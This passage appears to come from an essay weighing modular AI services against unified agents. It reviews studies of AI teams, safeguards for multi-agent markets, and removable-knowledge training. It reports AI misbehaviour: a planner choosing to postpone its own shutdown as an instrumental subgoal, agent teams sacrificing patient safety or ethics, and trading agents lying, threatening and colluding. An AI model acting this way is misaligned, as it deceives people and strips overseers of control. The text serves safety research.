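| Action | Chance of opening by 1 June | Chance of a serious injury |
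|---|---|---|
| Keep to the current schedule | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Pay the builders to work nights | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Skip the load test | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If the program picks the action that gives the bridge the best chance of opening on time, it skips the load test. The Predictor has no goal about when the bridge opens, and all its answers may be honest. But the program and the Predictor together choose actions for their expected outcomes, so the combined system is an agent.

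A gate can be just as short:

```
allowed = [a for a in actions if chance_of_injury(a) < 0.01]
choice  = max(allowed, key=chance_of_opening_on_time)
```

Now the program chooses night work. The program is an improvement on an agent with hidden goals, because anyone can read its goal and safety limit, and the county can change either.

However, the program's safety depends on the questions it sends to the Predictor. These cover only injuries, so the program doesn't account for patients in the hospital next door, who can't sleep through the building work. The Predictor might have estimated that harm accurately if the questions had covered it.

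The estimates also have to be accurate. The gate will block the third action unless the Predictor underestimates its risk by a factor of 30. But it will wrongly approve night work if the true risk is 0.02 and the Predictor estimates 0.002. A longer list of actions makes such errors more likely to matter, as with LeCun's planner and its critic.

Small risks also add up here, as they do with Scientist AI's guardrail. Over 500 independent decisions, each as risky as night work, the chance of at least one injury is about 63%.

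Instrumental subgoals can return in the same way. Suppose someone adds "postpone the update that would switch this program off" to the list of actions. The Predictor may correctly predict that this improves the chance of opening on time, and the program may then choose it, even though nobody trained any component to protect itself. The gate would need a question about loss of human control as well as one about injuries.

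The safety theorem by Bengio and colleagues covers neither agents like this one nor groups of interacting Predictors.

### Whether a group of agents acts as one

If two lines of code can make an agent, a large collection of services might become an agent by accident. In chapter 6 of his 2019 report, Drexler argues against a stronger assumption some people have made, that any system of rational agents must behave like a single agent.

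He accepts that each service may be rational in the technical sense. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. But consistency can be a very weak requirement. A program that does nothing satisfies it, and so does one that acts only once, because it makes no other choice that could conflict with the first.

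Drexler also points out that there is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents into one. Suppose three services vote on bridge designs A, B and C. One ranks them A-B-C, another B-C-A, and the third C-A-B. Each service is consistent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no utility function can describe the group's preferences.

Rational agents may settle on an outcome that they all like less than some alternative. A client may still want services to work against each other, for example by having one propose a plan and another criticise it. The client can also consult one service and then its competitor, which isn't possible with a single agent.

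This is a good argument against the claim that groups of agents *must* act as one. Drexler doesn't claim they never will, and he notes that evolution produced powerful agents from simpler cognitive systems. He expected harmful interactions between services to be routine and thought researchers would learn from them.

A system can also be dangerous without acting like an agent. A traffic jam has no goals, and none of the drivers want it, but it can still block an ambulance.

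Roman Leventov, commenting on Drexler's 2023 post, made the more general objection that aligned, interpretable components don't necessarily make an aligned, interpretable system. People who understand every component still have to work out what the components do together. He also wanted safety engineers to analyse how much a human gatekeeper would help, instead of assuming that one would.

The Alignment Research Center makes a similar point about a single model. One neuron can't be deceptive. Any deception would be in how the neurons interact, so a researcher who examined them one at a time would never find it.

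A modular system should be much easier to study than the billions of connections inside a network. Ten components form only 45 pairs, and if they all communicate through a central scaffold, there are ten channels to monitor. Leventov is right, though, that somebody has to do this extra work. In recent experiments with teams of language models, a simple structure with readable messages wasn't enough to keep the teams safe.

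### Teams of well-behaved models

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested single Claude models and teams of copies of the same model on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. In one task, a consultancy had to raise a regional bank's profits, a problem that a real lender had solved through discriminatory lending.

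With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. On the consulting tasks, the single agents scored 2.9 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of that gap came from single agents refusing the work, but it was still 2.3 points with refusals excluded. People who rated a sample of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical.

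The transcripts suggest why. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, usually did the work without raising any. When an agent objected or refused to take part, the others often stopped emailing it.

Giving each component of a modular system a narrow job and little information is meant to make it safer, but it also makes the component less able to detect that the whole project is harmful. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment in which models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks when they were given the whole task. When the researchers split the tasks into innocent-looking pieces and used a separate session for each, the refusal rate was 6% to 17%.

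The gap between teams and single agents varies by model and task. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and a medical task, but stayed the same on a news recommendation task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two GPT models, although one scored badly on ethics even when it worked alone, and the other struggled to send emails in the right format.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied the causes and tried to fix them. In its medical task, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average.

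No software could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Even with perfect diagnosis, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed. Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the same model did alone. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 5 for Opus 4.1. But on the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer can't predict how a team will behave from how safe or capable its model is when it works alone.

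Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the problem on diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and less likely to fix the harm if they found it. These differences in testing, finding and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the evidence was weaker on the news task.

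In assume-guarantee terms, each programmer had to guarantee something about one module, but nobody had to guarantee that the whole system was safe for patients. Having agents review each other's modules didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification for the whole system together with one agent responsible for meeting it.

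That agent could change any file in any module. The fix worked fairly well, but it gave one component the broad view and authority that modular designs try to avoid. A component that tested the finished system and could only block its release would fit those designs better. Someone should try it, though reviewers who could only request changes to individual modules didn't do well here.

These experiments show that testing the model alone isn't enough, even when no agent in the team has a bad motive. The tasks had a built-in conflict and all the agents in a team ran on the same model, so the results don't show that every modular system will be less safe than a single agent.

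### General intelligence from many limited agents

The teams in these experiments had a designer. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests that, without one, AGI could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone.

In one example, several agents work together to produce a financial report. One searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse them. A coordinating agent assigns the work and combines the results. The group can produce the report even if no single agent could. With enough agents and a good way of finding the right one for each job, such a network might eventually do almost anything a person can.

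It might not be obvious when this happened. Companies test individual models for dangerous abilities, but nobody would be testing the network. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve on its own, and for clusters that keep working closely together. A better coordinating program could also make the whole network suddenly more capable.

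Single models have become much more capable since December 2025, so a patchwork of systems may not be the first to reach general intelligence. But Tomašev and colleagues say their safeguards would also help manage several generally intelligent systems that interact.

The paper proposes four layers of defence: rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, live monitoring, and outside regulation. The market rules are the most distinctive part.

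- Agents would trade inside a sandbox, with controlled connections to the internet, banks and infrastructure.
- Before taking on a risky job, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.
- Agents would pay for the trouble they cause others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee for adding data.
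- Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity suddenly surged, as they do on stock exchanges.
- Each agent would register a role, which would determine what it could access. An agent that runs code couldn't directly call one that holds data, and would have to go through a monitored gateway.

The gateway could prevent the kind of combination Spera describes, such as the payroll reader working with the email sender. The bond is less convincing, because it deters only an agent or owner that minds losing the money. It also relies on the overseer noticing what went wrong.

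Tomašev and colleagues recognise several problems with the scheme. One, which they call the leakage problem, is that the market is valuable only if it affects the outside world, but every connection to that world is also a way for harm to get out. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so customers may choose unsafe ones. Whoever controls the market's central systems, whether a company or the patchwork itself, could switch off the safeguards. The layers also have to fail in different ways to provide much protection, which is hard to arrange if similar models do most of the monitoring.

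An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), points out that if such a market develops on its own and has completely open boundaries, it amounts to AI agents taking part in the ordinary human economy. That is closer to the present situation than the sandbox, which somebody would have to build and persuade companies to use.

Nobody has tested the full set of safeguards, but one experiment shows the kind of misbehavior they would have to handle. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) had language-model agents trade by email on behalf of different clients. Without prompts designed to make them misbehave, the agents sent false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts at collusion in 12.6% of their emails, and did so in all 20 runs. More capable models didn't behave noticeably worse, and they didn't particularly exploit weaker ones.

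The researchers could identify the lies because they had the true state of the simulated market and the agents' logged reasoning. An overseer in a real market would often have neither.

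## Whether separately trained components can compete with one general model

A modular design won't protect anyone if customers don't buy it. They might choose something else if separately trained components are less capable than one model trained on everything, or if the limits on each component make the system too slow. Researchers have tested the first possibility in small experiments. The best evidence on the second is what companies have chosen to build.

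### Modules that don't specialise

The simplest way to get specialised components would be to build a network out of modules, train it end to end, and let the modules specialise during training. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), Mittal, Bengio (who later proposed Scientist AI) and Lajoie tested whether this happens, using artificial tasks so that they knew the right division of labour in advance. For example, a label might indicate whether to add or multiply two numbers, and a well-organised network would have one module for each rule.

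Each modular network had as many modules as there were rules. Every module *m* produced an answer *y*ₘ and a weight *p*ₘ, and the network's output was the weighted sum

*y* = *p*₁*y*₁ + *p*₂*y*₂ + … + *p*_R *y*_R,

where *R* is the number of rules. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules, including ordinary single networks for comparison. They also built an ideal version, in which they assigned each rule to its own module themselves.

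The ideal version won most comparisons, and specialisation helped most when there were many rules. The ordinary modular networks also beat the single networks, but often only by a small margin, because their modules didn't divide the work properly. In one network, one module never became active and another covered two rules. Such problems got worse as the number of rules rose. The networks could have represented the ideal division, but end-to-end training didn't find it.

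So drawing ten boxes doesn't produce ten specialists. Designers who want each component to have one job have to enforce the division during training.

Older work also suggested that training components separately can be competitive. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) showed in simple experiments that training a modular network end to end can be inefficient and sometimes fails completely. *Modularizing Deep Learning via Pairwise Learning With Kernels* (2020) found that the first module of a two-module network learned the same function whether the modules were trained separately or together. However, that result came from toy data, so it is weak evidence about language models.

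### Experts trained apart

FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a much larger test. It is a mixture of experts, a common design in which each layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Developers normally train the experts and the router together, but FlexOlmo was meant to let organisations such as hospitals contribute data they can't share, so each expert had to be trained separately.

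The method starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner takes a copy, adds a second expert beside the original one, and trains the new expert on 50 billion tokens of the owner's data while the rest of the model stays frozen. Because every new expert learns to work alongside the same public model, the experts also work fairly well with each other. Each expert has a list of numbers that represents its kind of text. The router uses these lists to decide which experts to activate, so adding or removing an expert means adding or removing its list.

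Shi and colleagues simulated private data with collections such as news, code and Reddit posts. Their most informative comparison used four experts, one each for public text, mathematics, educational text and code, and averaged scores across 24 tests.

| Model | Average score | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
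| Code expert alone | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| FlexOlmo, with four experts | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, same data, twice the compute | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

Separate training scored 1.5 points higher than joint training at equal training compute, a small difference given that the comparison used only 100 questions per subtask. When joint training could use all the data, it beat separate training by 3.7 points but took about twice the compute. The combined model was worse at code than the code expert it included, so combining the experts lost some of what that expert had learned.

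The experts needed to be trained to work alongside the shared public model. When Shi and colleagues left out this part of the training, the average score fell to 38.8, barely above that of the public model alone.

A version with all eight experts has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any one token. It scored 52.4 on a wider set of tests, against 42.4 for the public model. In a separate comparison, a three-expert version beat an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with the same training budget by 52.8 to 49.8, but it needed 2.5 times as much computation to run because it uses several experts at once.

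Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks. Since no other part of the model had trained on that expert's data, deleting the expert removes the data's influence completely. While an expert is present, some of its training text can leak. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 mathematics documents and recovered 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% from a public model that had not been trained on them.

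These are good results for data owners, but FlexOlmo's experts are much less separate than the components in most safety proposals. They all start as copies of part of the public model, so they may share its mistakes. Inside the network, they exchange lists of numbers that people can't read. Removing an expert removes only what it added, not what the public model had already learned.

### Knowledge in a removable part

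A developer who wants a model without knowledge of dangerous biology could delete the relevant texts before training. But filters miss some of them, and the developer may want to keep the knowledge available to approved researchers. Removing the knowledge after training doesn't work well either, because a little further training often restores it.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) instead presents a training method that controls where a network stores what it learns. Ordinary training calculates how to adjust every parameter after each example. Gradient routing blocks or weakens some of these adjustments so that chosen examples mainly change a chosen region of the network, which developers can later delete.

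Researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They added extra neurons, routed the learning from selected words in those stories into these neurons, and deleted them after training. A little more training on the other stories repaired the damage from the deletion. When the researchers labelled only some of the forest stories, this method worked better than filtering out the labelled ones and training again. The method also worked on a 700-million-parameter model.

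The method can beat filtering because related knowledge tends to collect in the same region. In another test, Cloud and colleagues steered only the word "California" into one position in the network's internal state, but words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position.

In another experiment, an agent in a toy grid world learned to reach two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts, using a separate module for each. Deleting the ghost module steered the agent towards diamonds, even when only 1% of the training data had labels. Removing a behaviour is closer to what a safety designer wants than deleting facts, but good and bad behaviour are very easy to tell apart in a grid world.

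*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a successor method that removed biology learned from Wikipedia with less damage to other knowledge than filtering caused. The method tolerated mislabelled data and, unlike ordinary forgetting methods, resisted deliberate retraining to recover the removed knowledge. However, it needed more training compute to reach the same performance. No such method can stop somebody who has the dangerous texts from training the model on them again. At best, this takes about as much effort as teaching a model that never knew them.

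Separating knowledge is harder once a model has it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge from a trained mixture-of-experts model into new, removable experts. With the 2025 method alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, after the researchers deleted the new experts. The method had kept new biology knowledge out of the old experts but did not remove what they already contained. Two additional techniques helped, but deletion still left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the biology score, which a separate cleanup step had to remove.

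This is awkward for companies that want to turn an existing general model into several safer components, because doing so properly probably means planning for it before the most expensive part of training. Even then, a model without dangerous knowledge of biology can still plan, decide and spend money, so it also needs the other limits.

### The pressure to build agents

Even if separately trained components work almost as well as one model, their owner may still prefer an agent with fewer restrictions. Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tool AIs.

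People are slow, which limits how much a faster AI can speed up work they have to review. Suppose an AI system takes eight hours to design a footbridge, and an engineer takes two hours to review the design. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the job takes 2.08 hours instead of 10, and no further improvement in the AI can bring it below two. Without the engineer's review, the faster AI would finish in about five minutes.

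The human contribution may also shrink, and human review is a weak safeguard if reviewers introduce more errors than they correct. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

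Gwern's other reason is that choosing what to learn from makes a system more capable. If a supplier's bolts fail above some unknown load between 0 and 1,024 kilograms, an experimenter who tests the middle of the remaining range each time can find the limit to the nearest kilogram in 10 tests. An experimenter who picks loads at random would need around 2,000.

The Go program AlphaGo is a more impressive case. It first learned to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that never came up in the human games.

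Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can match any tool, because it can choose to only answer questions, and that it does better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and it doesn't account for the harm an agent can do by acting when it shouldn't.

The argument about speed is strong, but the argument about capability depends on a very broad idea of action, which includes choosing which part of an image to process and how long to keep calculating. Such choices can make a system more capable without giving it goals in the outside world. AlphaGo, for example, acted only within games of Go during self-play. An ordinary program could choose the loads for the bolt tests, much as Bengio wants a scaffold to choose experiments for Scientist AI.

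But some skills are hard to learn without acting in realistic settings. A model that has to repair a large program over many hours benefits from practising on large programs and seeing what works. Companies now train their models this way, which supports this part of Gwern's argument.

### Who chooses the strategy

In chapter 27 of his 2019 report, Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over decisions when speed matters, as in missile guidance and financial trading. He denies that the same pressure applies to strategy. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and less urgency, and it's often unclear what counts as the best result. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can benefit from its ability and still make the choice themselves.

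The footbridge fits this well. Construction takes months, so nobody gains much by saving the engineer's two hours.

Drexler also thinks a slow decision can allow a fast response. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but the strategy provides for immediate retaliation. In an emergency, a leader could look through a list of options and choose quickly by instinct. Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority, because the risks of handing over decisions grow and the benefits shrink as the decisions become more important.

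He is probably right that most leaders will want to stay in charge. But choosing by instinct from a list an AI wrote is a weak form of control. Tactical decisions can also add up to a strategy. A company whose AI sets every price and picks every supplier may end up in a new business without anyone having decided to enter it.

A commenter on Drexler's 2023 review of the report argued that services may do everything the productive economy needs, but an owner who only wants more money would still value an agent that earns it in any way it can, with little or no supervision. This case is harder for Drexler to answer because he assumes that leaders have preferences an AI might get wrong, while this owner's only preference is for more money, which a bank balance measures quite well. Fear of prosecution might still make the owner supervise the agent, but that depends on the law.

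Others in the discussion argued about war, where an open agency's slowness would matter most. One participant thought defenders would need unified agents, both for speed and because a unified agent can consider the whole situation at once. The security services that Drexler hopes to have in place by then could make up for an open agency's disadvantages with far more resources than any attacker, but only if the defenders are ahead when the attack comes.

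### What companies had built by late 2026

Companies did build agents, for roughly the commercial reasons Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI labs pursue agency because their users want it and it makes business sense. But many of the most capable systems are teams of agents, which at first looks more like Drexler's picture.

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows how such a team works together. In September 2026 the company published a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days. People occasionally commented on priorities, but Anthropic reports that they wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's work on them, and proved them. Early attempts failed because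 the agents lost track of the project. Prove2Me, a platform that recorded which statements depended on which, solved this problem.

Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) described a second run with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them. All the agents ran the same early version of Claude Fable 5.2, and their instructions made one the lead and the other 999 helpers. They claimed tasks and shared notes through a database. The team finished in 28.7 hours and used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first team.

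The separate components in this system mostly contained and checked the agents. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no internet access. A classifier examined every command and file edit before it took effect, and a monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. Lean checked the proofs, which matters a great deal when all the agents are copies of one model, because Lean will reject a faulty step even if all 1,000 agents accept it. Few other kinds of work have a verifier this good.

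The second team also managed with much less imposed structure than the first. It had advantages, including a newer model and 47 results that the first team had already proved, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the second team's result suggests that better models may need less elaborate scaffolding. If so, designers can't count on companies to keep dividing up the work for the sake of performance, and will have to justify the division on safety grounds alone.

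Other agent teams are also built on a single model. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system, at a cost of $20,000. Google (2026) reported that agent teams in its Antigravity software, paired with Gemini 3.7 Flash, had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science. The agents criticise one another's work, but Google describes pairing the software with one model, not a set of separately trained specialists.

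Drexler was right that dividing work among roles would be useful, but most of the division happens after training. The reason is probably more economic than technical. Barnett argued that once a company has paid for a general model, it can fill another role for little more than the cost of running another copy. A separately trained component needs its own data, training and upgrades, and the next general model may outperform it. ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI for much the same reason.

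None of these projects tested whether separately trained specialists would have done worse. FlexOlmo suggests that the drop in performance might be modest, at least for small models that share a common base. But even a modest drop can lose a developer customers, and the safety benefit goes mostly to other people.

Even a company indifferent to safety has a commercial reason to give its agents clear interfaces that limit how they interact. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Claude agents worked together efficiently when they could treat each other as tools, with well-defined requests and results, but had more trouble as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

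Companies will also pay for a separate gate if it lets them sell a product. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes the safeguards in an earlier version, in which separate AI classifiers looked for dangerous requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. Anthropic set these classifiers cautiously, so they also caught some harmless requests, but this let it release a very capable model to the public sooner.
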